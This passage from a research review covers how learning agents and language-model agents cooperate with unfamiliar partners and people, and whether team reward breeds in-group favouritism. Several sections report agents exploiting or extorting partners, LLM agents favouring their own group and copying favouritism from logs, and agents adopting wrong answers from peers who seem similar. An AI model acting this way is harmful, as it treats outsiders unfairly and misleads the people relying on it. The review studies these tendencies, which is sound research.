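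For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps with a copy of itself. This training excluded the five standard kitchens, yet the agents had a higher average cross-play score in them than agents that had trained there, including Fictitious Co-Play agents. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play or with E3T, a strong method that adds random moves to the partner during self-play, scored zero on 100 further kitchens that none of the agents had seen.

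Jha and colleagues think that training in a single kitchen teaches an agent sequences of movements, such as going to the third square from the left, whereas changing kitchens forces it to learn the task itself. When they gave agents trained in changing kitchens another 100 million steps of practice in one standard kitchen, the agents did better there with new partners but worse in unfamiliar kitchens.

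This is good evidence that self-play can produce an agent that works with others. However, part of the gain probably comes from encountering more situations in training. Gessler and colleagues had already closed much of the cross-play gap in four of these kitchens by starting training from unusual positions. New layouts also can't remove every convention. Both cooks see the same kitchen, so a private rule such as "whoever is carrying an onion goes first" would work in every layout and could survive training. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) proposes testing new teammates and new layouts separately, which would help separate these effects.

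Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two standard kitchens, to play short rounds with different agents in random order. The agents trained across kitchens scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play did, but lower than E3T, which had trained in the kitchens being tested. People nevertheless rated the agents trained across kitchens as the most enjoyable partners and the best at adapting, and collided with them least often. The researchers suggest that an agent may score lower by adapting to a person's poor plan than by following its own. As in the soccer games, a higher score didn't always mean more considerate play. The study didn't test how the agents would treat people outside the kitchen, and the researchers note that nobody has properly studied whether similar training could produce a machine able to harm people it has never met.

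### Leading as well as following

An agent trained to adapt to any teammate can do badly when paired with a copy of itself. If the stranger in the aisle runs the same program as robot A, each will stop and wait for the other to show its habits. Even if one moves, they may settle on a worse convention than they could have used.

Sriraman and colleagues designed ConventionPlay, released in October 2026, to deal with this. They first train a population by self-play, then use its cross-play scores to group agents that follow the same convention. Next they train a second set of partners, each able to adapt to only some of the conventions. The final agent trains with both sets. It has to find out whether a partner can adapt and, if so, which convention is the best one they can both use.

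An agent can sometimes earn more for its team by insisting on a better convention than the one its partner starts with. Suppose two players meet for 20 rounds and earn nothing when their actions don't match. The partner starts with a convention that earns 4 points a round, and the agent spends the first three rounds insisting on one that earns 10. If the partner can't change, the agent gives in and the team earns 68 points instead of the 80 it would have earned by using the partner's convention throughout. If the partner switches after the third round, the team earns 170. Insisting therefore raises the team's expected score if more than about 12% of partners can switch.

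The table gives normalized scores for tasks in which every convention has a different value. "Best rival" is the highest score among seven versions of earlier methods, and the ConventionPlay scores are for the better of its two ways of grouping conventions.

| Task | Fixed partners: best rival | ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: best rival | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same action | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
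| Meet at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Build an object together | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

In the building task, agents trained with earlier methods often got stuck because each waited for the other to decide first. ConventionPlay agents broke the deadlock. They had a small loss in the action-matching game because they spent three to six rounds trying to change a stubborn partner, while most other agents gave in within three.

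All the agents received the same reward, so what was best for the agent was also best for its partner. Where interests conflict, an agent could learn how far its partner will adapt and use that to exploit it, as the agents that learned extortion in the prisoner's dilemma did. Sriraman and colleagues tested only small sets of conventions and did not test conflicting interests.

### Policies written as programs

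The highest scores now come from general-purpose language models. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents a description of a game and up to two hours to write a program that would play it well with independently written partners. The agents could revise their programs but could test them only in self-play, and they had no access to the internet or the game's source code. The finished program played without help from the language model.

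The next table shows cross-play scores in the simpler kitchens of OvercookedV2, between programs from six separate runs.

| How the other cook can learn the recipe | Best method in the original benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button reveals it | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Feedback after each delivery | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| The partner's choice of ingredients | 112 | 191 | 196 |

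The middle row is the most striking because no fixed reading of signals can work with every partner there. The programs signalled their planned actions, detected when a partner departed from a convention, and changed their behaviour to form a new one. In the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3 in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play. With imperfect memory, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 6.9, while human pairs averaged 5.7 in a small sample of 25 games.

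These programs have some background in common, since language models learn from much of the same text. But programs from different companies' models also worked together, and performance held up in two newly designed kitchens. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six benchmark kitchens when asked, so it probably hadn't memorized solutions to them. Shared background knowledge may still help, as it does when people meet. Weaker models did worse.

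Language models can also learn a convention from a written description. Many Hanabi players use a published set called the H-group conventions, which the bot Will-Hanabi also follows. Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents the beginners' level of these rules, with examples. The table shows the effect on Claude Fable 5.1, both when it played with Will-Hanabi and when it played with bots trained on records of human games.

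| Agent | With Will-Hanabi | With bots trained on human games |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 5.19 | 19.70 |
| Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 14.87 | 19.34 |
| Fable 5.1, conventions supplied | 20.25 | 18.17 |
| Neural network guided by Fable's program | 21.69 | 20.98 |

Once Fable was told the rules, its program's score with Will-Hanabi rose close to the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with itself. The program's score with the other bots, which may not follow the same rules, fell by about a point, although GPT-6 Astra's score with them rose slightly. Providing a few pages of text therefore achieved what years of work on avoiding conventions could not, but it required somebody to know which conventions the partner used.

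The last row combines both approaches. A neural network learned from the shared self-play score, with an added incentive to choose the moves Fable's program would have chosen. It scored 24.31 when playing with itself, so the incentive barely lowered its score within its own team. The written program alone scored only 21.81.

### A shared reward and a shared goal

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that team reward itself makes agents fail with strangers. The agents in POAM, Cross-environment Cooperation and ConventionPlay and the guided Hanabi network all learned from a reward they shared with their partners. The researchers got better results by changing the partners, environments or guidance that accompanied that reward.

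Greater capability alone doesn't make agents work well with strangers. Chirra and colleagues reran the coding agents with instructions to get the highest score in self-play. The more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores, because they were better at exploiting private conventions. Greater capability improved cross-play when the instruction was to work with independent partners. So a developer who wants an agent to work with strangers has to make that part of the agent's goal.

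Nearly all of this evidence concerns strangers who share a goal. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out that the definition of ad hoc teamwork allows agents to have their own rewards, but that the vast majority of studies give the newcomer and its teammates a single shared reward. Wang and colleagues also assume that the unfamiliar agents aren't working against the newcomer.

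In the warehouse, an agent trained this way could learn to recognize a robot that always blocks the aisle and respond by always using the bay. That is the right response to a teammate, but it would let a rival firm's robot exploit the agent.

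## How well do these agents work with people?

People play more slowly than trained agents, change their approach during a game and bring habits from elsewhere. Agents trained only with copies of themselves usually cope badly with this. Agents trained with varied partners do much better, at least in games where the person and the agent share a goal. There is far less evidence about games where their goals differ.

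### Self-play agents in a shared kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version of Overcooked that many later studies use. Each soup takes three onions and earns both cooks 20 points. The paper compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a group whose members played one another, and agents trained with a model of human play as their partner.

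To make this model, they recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to predict a player's next action, a method called behaviour cloning. They used half of the games to make the agent's training partner and the other half to make a separate human proxy, a model that stands in for people in tests.

The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the proxy. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because the proxy was a weaker cook. But an agent trained directly with the proxy did much better with it, so a better partner was possible. The agent trained with the other human model came closer to that agent's score than the self-play agents did.

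The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model earned significantly more points with people than either of the others. It scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. In some cases, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people.

The self-play agents' mistakes came from the habits of their training partners. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model kept to the shorter route when it carried a plate, but tended to follow the person's choice when it carried onions.

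The differences were smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people adapt. When a self-play agent always took the same route to deliver soup, people learned to keep out of its way, which the proxy could not do. A test with a proxy can therefore make an inflexible agent look worse than it is, without showing that people have to adapt to it.

Training with the human model may also have helped because the model behaved erratically, which exposed its partner to more situations. Perhaps any erratic partner would have had the same effect. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent in many kitchens. In the later trial of Cross-environment Cooperation, people enjoyed playing with agents that had never trained on human data, which makes the explanation more plausible.

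### Why train with beginners?

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to replace records of human play with a more varied set of artificial partners. In the first stage of their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved three versions of each: one before any training, one that had reached half of its final reward, and the finished agent. In the second stage, they froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to earn the highest shared reward with partners drawn from this collection. Because the partners could no longer learn, the new agent had to adapt to them.

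The separate training runs supply partners with different conventions, such as passing on the left or the right, and the early versions add different levels of skill. If every finished partner reliably fills the pot, an agent that trains only with them might learn to stand beside it holding a dish. When a beginner then forgets the last ingredient, the soup won't cook and both players will keep waiting. An agent that has trained with half-trained partners has encountered this before and can fetch the ingredient itself.

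The early versions turned out to matter a great deal. The table shows average deliveries per game with three kinds of unfamiliar partner.

| Partner in the test | Trained with all versions | Finished versions only | Finished versions with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

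Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with different agents in different kitchens. After every second game, they rated their preference between their last two partners on a five-point scale. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups on average, and people preferred it to every other agent. They also preferred an agent trained with a model of human behavior to one trained in a group, although the two delivered about the same number of soups with people.

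The movement records may help explain why people liked the Fictitious Co-Play agent. It moved in 35% of time steps, more than the other agents, probably because it got stuck behind people less often. It also used both pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

The rival agent was trained with very little human data, so the trial doesn't show that such data is unnecessary. Strouse and colleagues collected five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and used only half of them to make the rival's training partner. They suggest combining the two methods by training with several different models of people.

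CoMeDi, the method that used mixed play to prevent sabotage, also did well with people. In a trial with 25 users by Sarkar and colleagues, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner in the ring-shaped kitchen. The trial was small, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

### Good scores and unpopular partners

In Hanabi, a good team score has not reliably predicted whether people like their partner. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) cites a 2021 trial by Ho Chit Siu and colleagues in which people preferred a rule-based partner to a learned one, although the scores were similar. The learned partner was trained with Other-Play, a method designed to help agents cooperate with partners they haven't trained with.

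*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 241 people and eight agents. The joint score of a person and an agent again only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent. Better predictors included the variety of the agent's actions, its ability to work with other AI agents, and how often it made moves that were clearly good or bad in themselves. An example of a bad move is discarding a card that the hints have already shown to be playable.

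This makes sense if people judge a partner by its individual moves. Suppose two agents each average 15 points with people, but one plays steadily while the other mixes brilliant moves with the occasional discard of a card its partner has just identified as playable. The person may conclude that the second agent isn't paying attention. Something similar happened in *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), where participants rated one agent, called Ignorant, differently from the rest on nearly every question and often complained that it wasn't a good teammate.

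Tests between AI agents can't replace these ratings. In the AI-only games that Siu and colleagues ran before their trial, the Other-Play agent had the highest average score with unrelated partners of the eight agents tested, at 16.4 points. SmartBot, a rule-based agent that follows common human conventions, averaged 10.4. A tester who used these scores to choose an agent for working with strangers would have picked the Other-Play agent, which people rated poorly in 2021.

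### Why Capture the Flag went better

Team-trained agents received their most favourable human ratings in Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. In 2019, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained a population of agents to play it in teams, and people who played alongside the agents rated them well as teammates. But similar group training produced poor partners for people in Overcooked.

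Carroll and colleagues suggest that in Capture the Flag, and in mixed human–AI teams in Dota 2, the advantage may have come from the agents' individual skill. A fast agent with good aim can win games for a team even if it coordinates badly with its human teammates. Individual skill can't make up for bad coordination in the Overcooked kitchen called Forced Coordination, where neither cook can deliver a soup alone, or in Hanabi, where players depend on their partners for information about their own cards.

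An agent's wrong expectations also do less harm in competition than in cooperation. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent assumes its human opponent will play perfectly and chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points. If the person makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent assumes its human partner will play perfectly and chooses a move that could earn 8 points. If the person makes a mistake, the team gets 1. An agent that has never played with people can therefore do well against them but badly as their partner.

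| Task | How far one player's skill can carry the team | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | A long way | Team-trained agents rated well |
| Overcooked | Depends on the kitchen | Self-play agents did poorly, and varied training partners helped |
| Hanabi | Very little | Similar scores, but people preferred rule-based partners |

The Capture the Flag ratings still show that people can enjoy playing alongside agents trained for a team. Researchers could separate teamwork from skill by adapting the method that MacAlpine and Stone used for robot soccer to mixed teams of people and agents.

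### Partners that avoid certain places

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results with people in Overcooked. The method trains partners that lose points when they come close to a particular state of the game. If that state involves standing on the tile to the left of a pot, for example, the partner has to reach the pot another way or pass ingredients across the counter. Blocking different states produces partners that work in different but still sensible ways.

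The agent trains on the ordinary shared reward. Half of its partners are copies of itself and the rest are these restricted partners, and it isn't told which state its partner is avoiding. Some states are essential, such as the one in which a cook picks up a dish, and blocking them would produce useless partners, so the method blocks them less often as training goes on.

In May 2026, Kang and colleagues reported a trial with 40 people, each of whom played 35 one-minute games covering seven methods and five kitchens. The researchers didn't tell participants which method they were playing with. State Blocking had the highest score in every kitchen and the fewest collisions per delivery. Participants also gave it the highest ratings for coordinating well as a team. The table shows averages per game for four of the methods.

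| Method | Deliveries | Items received from the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| E3T | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| State Blocking | 2.9 | 2.2 |

E3T made nearly as many deliveries as State Blocking but rarely took anything its partner passed to it. An agent like this can score well by working around a person without really cooperating with them.

State Blocking clearly works with people, but this trial probably exaggerates its lead over Fictitious Co-Play. Kang and colleagues built Fictitious Co-Play's set of partners from 10 self-play runs instead of 32, and saved the first version from each run after 10 million training steps. The set therefore contained no untrained partners and perhaps few weak ones, although Strouse and colleagues had found weak partners essential. Kang and colleagues also tuned State Blocking, their own method, separately for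 each kitchen.

### What people read into a hint

The Convention Gap, from September 2026, looks more closely at what people expect from an AI partner. Fukushima and colleagues subtracted the actual failure rate from the rate predicted from literal information, the same measure of Hanabi conventions described earlier for off-belief agents. A large gap suggests that the partner's choice of hints conveyed more than their literal content.

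The data come from 425 online games between people and 2,040 games in which 228 people played with one of three rule-based agents. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, choose a hint by considering what it will lead the person to do. The third, Outer, gives informative hints without considering this. The table covers only the cards that people played.

| Person's partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
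|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |

Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the person's hand than the other agents' hints did. But when people played a card right after a hint from Outer, the play failed 30.8% of the time, compared with about 8% for Full and Intentional. People seem to have taken hints as suggestions to play the card, which Outer's hints often weren't. A partner that sticks to literal facts can therefore mislead people, which is a problem for methods that try to remove conventions altogether.

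People's habits could also fail with AI partners. When two people played together, cards that no hint had pointed to failed 22.3% of the time, compared with 68.5% expected from the literal information. With AI partners, such cards failed 84.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% expected. This may be because these partners tend to point out playable cards first, so the cards they don't point out are worse than average.

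Games between people can't be compared directly with the human–AI games, because they came from a website whose community teaches a system of conventions. The comparison between the three agents is stronger, because the original experiment assigned an agent at random for each game. Full and Intentional also each beat Outer among people who had played with both that agent and Outer. This check matters because two participants supplied 53% of the human plays in the AI games. None of the three agents had learned from a team reward, so the study shows what people need from a partner but doesn't show the effects of training on team reward.

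### Do human proxies keep people's conventions?

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use human proxies, which are models that imitate people. In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal tested whether these models keep the conventions of the people they imitate.

Experienced Hanabi players use a convention called the finesse. One player hints at a card, and the other responds by playing a different card, from a position in the hand that the convention fixes in advance. On 193 occasions in the online games, a person played a card that no hint had touched immediately after a colour hint about another card. Based only on the literal content of the hints, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. Off-belief agents at level 5 almost never play this way, even though they average about 24 points, compared with 18.5 for the people in these games.

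Fukushima and Puphal trained a behavioural clone on 1,700 games between people. The table compares the clone's convention gap with that of people. The gap is positive when cards failed less often than the literal information predicted, and negative when they failed more often.

| Card played | People | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Newest card, straight after a colour hint about it | about +51 | +59.9 |
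| Any card, straight after a colour hint about another card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| Any card, straight after a number hint about another card | +41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, never hinted | +48.8 | −32.0 |
| Older card, never hinted | +43.2 | −17.6 |

The clone kept the most common convention and lost the rarer ones. It still played cards it had received no hints about, but in the wrong situations, and when it played its newest card without a hint, the play failed 95.5% of the time. This was probably because each type of unhinted play made up only about 1% of the plays in the human training data. Behaviour cloning itself wasn't the cause, since a clone of the level 5 agent, trained the same way on a similar number of games, kept most of that agent's pattern.

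An important weakness of this test is that the human clone played with a level 5 agent that rarely uses the finesse, so an expert person might have misread that agent's hints too. Fukushima and Puphal used this pairing because the human clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself. Real people playing with AI partners also did worse than chance on cards that no hint had touched. The researchers point out that the clone of the level 5 agent had a gap of +2.6 on its newest unhinted cards with the same partner, but that clone was imitating its partner and had no human habits to misapply. A fairer test would pair experienced people and their clone with the same agent.

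Even so, a good score with a proxy is weak evidence that an agent understands people's less common signals. If the proxy never uses the finesse properly, an agent that can't understand it can score just as well. The proxy's blunders could also make a good agent look bad. Both problems apply to the coding agents' Hanabi scores with bots trained on human games, although those bots may be better imitations. Cloning became more accurate with more data, and the proxies in AH2AC2, a benchmark for human–AI coordination, learned from 147,621 games and then improved through further self-play. Fukushima and Puphal did not test those proxies.

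Proxies are more reliable for choosing which agents to try with people. In trials by their own developers, Fictitious Co-Play and State Blocking each ranked first with proxies and again with people. But tests with proxies can't show whether people would find an agent annoying, and a proxy built from cooperative games reveals little about how people behave when a partner takes advantage of them.

### When the person wants something else

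All the trials so far gave the person and the agent the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a mild disagreement in Overcooked, in which a person who dislikes onions tries to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignores this and adds onions to the pot, producing a mixed soup that is worth nothing. It has trained with partners of many skill levels, but all of them wanted the highest score. The paper addresses this by adding training partners with other preferences.

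In a social dilemma, the agent can gain at the person's expense. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) studied this with 501 people and a game called Coins, in which two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If each player takes ten coins of their own colour, both end with 10 points. If five of the agent's ten coins are instead the person's colour, the agent still gets 10 points but the person ends with 0.

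The researchers used self-play to train agents with two of the social value orientations described earlier, 0° (selfish) and 45° (prosocial). The selfish agents learned to take every coin. Half of these coins raised the two players' combined score by 1 point and the other half lowered it by 1, so it stayed around zero. The prosocial agents learned to leave the other player's coins alone. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its moves with random ones.

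In the first study, 101 people played three one-minute games with each of the four agents and earned 10 cents per point. They rated how warm and competent each agent seemed and said which of their last two partners they preferred. A second study, with 99 people, added 2 points to every payoff so that nobody could lose points. In the third, 301 people played one game with one agent and then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone.

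People rated the prosocial agents as much warmer and preferred them to the selfish ones. In all three studies, ratings of warmth and competence predicted people's preferences better than their scores did. In the third study, each step up in rated warmth about doubled the odds that a person would choose to keep playing with the agent. In the first two studies, however, people liked an agent slightly less if it seemed more competent. They also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient one, perhaps because an efficient selfish agent takes more of their coins.

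Some people took advantage of the prosocial agents. One wrote that they "stole some of their coins because it was easy", and felt bad about it. Another described an agent as too nice and tried not to take many points from it. Guilt may therefore partly protect a generous agent, but McKee and colleagues note that other research found people keen to exploit benevolent AI. Participants described the selfish agents angrily, and one wanted to delete the program.

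This result is encouraging in one respect, because the prosocial agents learned to be considerate among themselves and were then considerate toward people they had never met. But it is very weak evidence about team reward, because the agents were trained to value equal shares, not the team's total. People also looked like any other player to the agents, so the study could not detect a bias against humans as an out-group. Researchers have since looked for that bias in language models. The games lasted a minute, the agents were small networks, and the most a person could lose was a few dollars.

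There is even less evidence about people outside the game. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee that an agent will serve its partner's welfare, and that the partner may want to harm others. An agent that follows a person's lead well could then help cause that harm. None of these trials included a bystander, so none could measure whether agents would do this.

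## Do agents favour their own group at others' expense, and is team reward the cause?

So far, there is little evidence that team reward causes in-group favouritism, which means treating one's own group better only because it is one's own. The agents in the Coins study couldn't tell people from other players. Language models can read group labels, and many treat their own group better, but they do so in experiments without team reward. Small learning agents whose teams are defined only by a shared reward have often cooperated with other teams too.

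### Teams made by reward alone

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, put learning agents in teams and varied how much weight each agent gave to itself, its team and everybody. They call this set of weights a "credo". An agent's reward is

r = ψ · (own points) + φ · (team average) + ω · (population average),

where the three weights add up to 1. With φ = 1, the agent has a full team reward. The sharing formula described earlier gave no weight to anyone outside the team, but here ω does.

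In their main experiment, 25 agents in five equal teams played a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. An agent that cooperates gives up c points, and its partner gains 5. Each agent could see which team its partner belonged to, but not which member it was. The researchers tested c at 1, 2 and 3, and the chance of meeting a teammate at 6%, 20% and 50%.

They first calculated what an agent with a full team reward should do if it had to choose before learning its partner's team. Cooperating with a teammate gains the two of them (5 − c)/2 points each on average, while cooperating with anyone else costs the team c points. Cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(5 + c), which is 33% when cooperating costs 1 point, 57% when it costs 2 and 75% when it costs 3. Only one of the nine settings meets its threshold.

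An agent that can see which team its partner is on should be more selective. If c is 1, cooperating with an outsider takes 1 point from the agent's team and gives 5 to somebody whose points don't count in the agent's reward. The best policy under a full team reward is therefore to cooperate with teammates and defect against everybody else.

The agents did not learn this policy. When cooperation cost 1 point and the chance of meeting a teammate was 20%, agents with a full team reward soon cooperated with their teammates, and almost all also learned to cooperate with other teams. They learned to cooperate in five of the nine settings. Agents that put all the weight on the population cooperated with everyone, and purely selfish agents defected against everyone. At a cost of 1, agents still cooperated even when they gave themselves a weight of 0.2, and they did so more often if most of the remaining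 weight was on the team rather than the population. Cooperation became less common as the cost rose to 3.

Radke and colleagues suggest that a shared reward varies less from one encounter to the next, and that success with teammates strongly encourages agents to cooperate in general. If so, a habit of cooperation learned within the team can extend to outsiders. But the agents' team would have earned more reward if they had defected against outsiders. A better learner might discover this, so more capable agents could be less generous.

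The researchers also used the river-cleaning game, with six agents in three teams of two.

| Weight on self | Weight on team | Weight on population | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |

When all agents shared all rewards, four cleaned the river and only two picked apples. When agents cared mostly about their own team, two of the teams each sent one member to clean, which left four agents to pick. The third team benefited without cleaning. Cleaning the river helps every team, so the teams that cleaned weren't necessarily being generous.

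All these teams learned alongside one another, and none gained from another's losses. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst an agent could do to an outsider was to withhold help. The experiments show that team reward doesn't always produce favouritism, but they didn't test how the same agents would treat a rival or a newcomer.

### Favouritism from a label

Psychologists have a standard test of whether group membership alone causes favouritism. In the minimal-group allocation task, which dates to Henri Tajfel's experiments around 1970, researchers assign people to meaningless groups and ask each person to divide points between two others. Participants know only which group each recipient belongs to, yet they often give more to members of their own group.

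In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (January 2026), Wang, Gu and colleagues gave this task to 64 language-model agents in two groups. An agent chose one of 13 columns, each of which fixed the points for both recipients. The columns ranged from favouring one recipient to favouring the other, with a neutral middle. There were three sets of columns, in which the other side lost two points, one point or half a point for each point the agent's own side gained. For comparison, the agents also divided points between two recipients from the same group.

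The agents favoured their own group in all three sets when both groups consisted of agents. This bias disappeared when the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, and they chose columns near the middle, much as they did when both recipients came from one group.

This is the opposite of what one would expect from agents that see humanity as a rival group. However, Wang and colleagues report that the bias can return when an agent isn't sure that the other party is human. This matters outside the laboratory, because an agent that receives an email or a forum message often can't tell whether a person wrote it.

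The researchers suggest that models learn favouritism from human writing, where it is common, and that a separate learned norm about treating people well suppresses it when the model recognizes a human. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test where either tendency came from. No agent received a team reward during the experiment, so team reward can't have produced the bias there.

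### When giving costs something

In the usual minimal-group task, an agent gives away points that it could not have kept. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, argues that this setup exaggerates the effect of group labels, and that agents mainly copy the behaviour they have seen in their group.

Chen ran about 4,400 small societies of agents, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the core experiments, eight agents in two arbitrary groups played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. The agents then made separate one-off decisions. In one version they had to give away all ten points, and in the other they could keep some.

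The table shows favouritism, measured as points given to the agent's own side minus points given to the other side. The label effect is the favouritism that visible group names produce when the agent has no history. The history effect is the additional favouritism that the ten rounds produce.

| Model | Label effect, giving is free | Label effect, giving is costly | History effect, giving is free | History effect, giving is costly |
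|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The label effect dropped on all twelve OpenAI models where it had been large, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. Some of this drop comes from how favouritism is scored. An agent that keeps seven points and gives the other three to its own side scores only 3, although it gives the outsider nothing. Without a history, most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points. With a history, they kept at most 2.8, so they had more points to divide unequally. The table therefore probably overstates how far agents switch from labels to history.

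Chen's next experiment is more convincing because Chen wrote the histories instead of letting them develop, and so controlled what each agent had seen. The table below shows favouritism after four histories, with the group labels hidden in the final decision. In the history for the last column, each group favoured itself, but the particular outsider had been generous to the agent and the particular group member had been stingy.

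| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Generous outsider, stingy insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All 15 OpenAI models favoured the other group if they had seen their own group do so, so their loyalty to their own side was not fixed. The stronger models also rewarded a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group, while the four smallest favoured the member of their own group.

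A model that looks fair can still favour its own group. In live games, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so each society it formed had a history of even splits. But when Chen showed it a history in which groups favoured themselves, it copied them. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly didn't copy favouritism towards its own group, though it did copy generosity towards the other group, so models don't always follow the history they are shown.

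The size of these effects depends on the wording of the prompt. When Chen rewrote the task in plain prose, GPT-4.1 mini's history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10. Only nine of the OpenAI models showed the effect under every wording, and Chen makes the strong claim about those nine.

If agents copy what they see, team training could teach favouritism by showing them thousands of episodes in which teammates help each other. Chen's experiment doesn't test this, because the agents read their history in the prompt and their weights never changed. But it suggests that an agent with no team training could start to favour a group after reading logs of a project whose members help only each other.

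### Believing peers who seem similar

Favouritism can also affect whom an agent believes. In *Truth or Tribe* (May 2026), Lei, Wang and colleagues gave each agent a persona, such as a software engineer who values logical reasoning. The agent answered a multiple-choice question, received two peers' answers, one from a peer with a similar persona and one from a peer with a different one, and then answered again. To measure how much peers misled agents, the researchers counted only agents whose first answer was correct.

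When the two peers gave different wrong answers, agents more often adopted the answer of the peer more similar to them. The first two columns of figures below show how much more often, in percentage points, when the gap in similarity between the peers was slight and when it was large. The last two show the agents' accuracy when one peer was right and the gap was large. All the figures come from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge.

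| Model | Bias, slight gap | Bias, large gap | Accuracy, dissimilar peer is right | Accuracy, similar peer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 20.8 | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 | 20.3 | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 35.5 | 49.8% | 86.1% |

The bias nearly disappeared when the researchers hid the peers' personas. Instructing agents to judge answers by their content alone reduced it more than two more elaborate methods did. GPT-4o was most biased in the subjects it found hardest, which suggests that it relied on similarity when unsure of the answer.

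Expertise probably doesn't fully explain why agents trust similar peers more. On a statistics question, an agent playing a software engineer could sensibly trust a data scientist over a painter. But an agent playing a painter would have the same reason to trust the data scientist, and the personas came from a large and varied collection.

The bias does look larger when an agent chooses between two peers. When GPT-4o heard from only one peer, who was wrong, it adopted the answer 38.3% of the time if the peer was similar and 30.8% of the time if the peer was dissimilar. That 7.5-point gap would still harm a team that needs its members to listen to outside experts.

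### Favours that harm other teams

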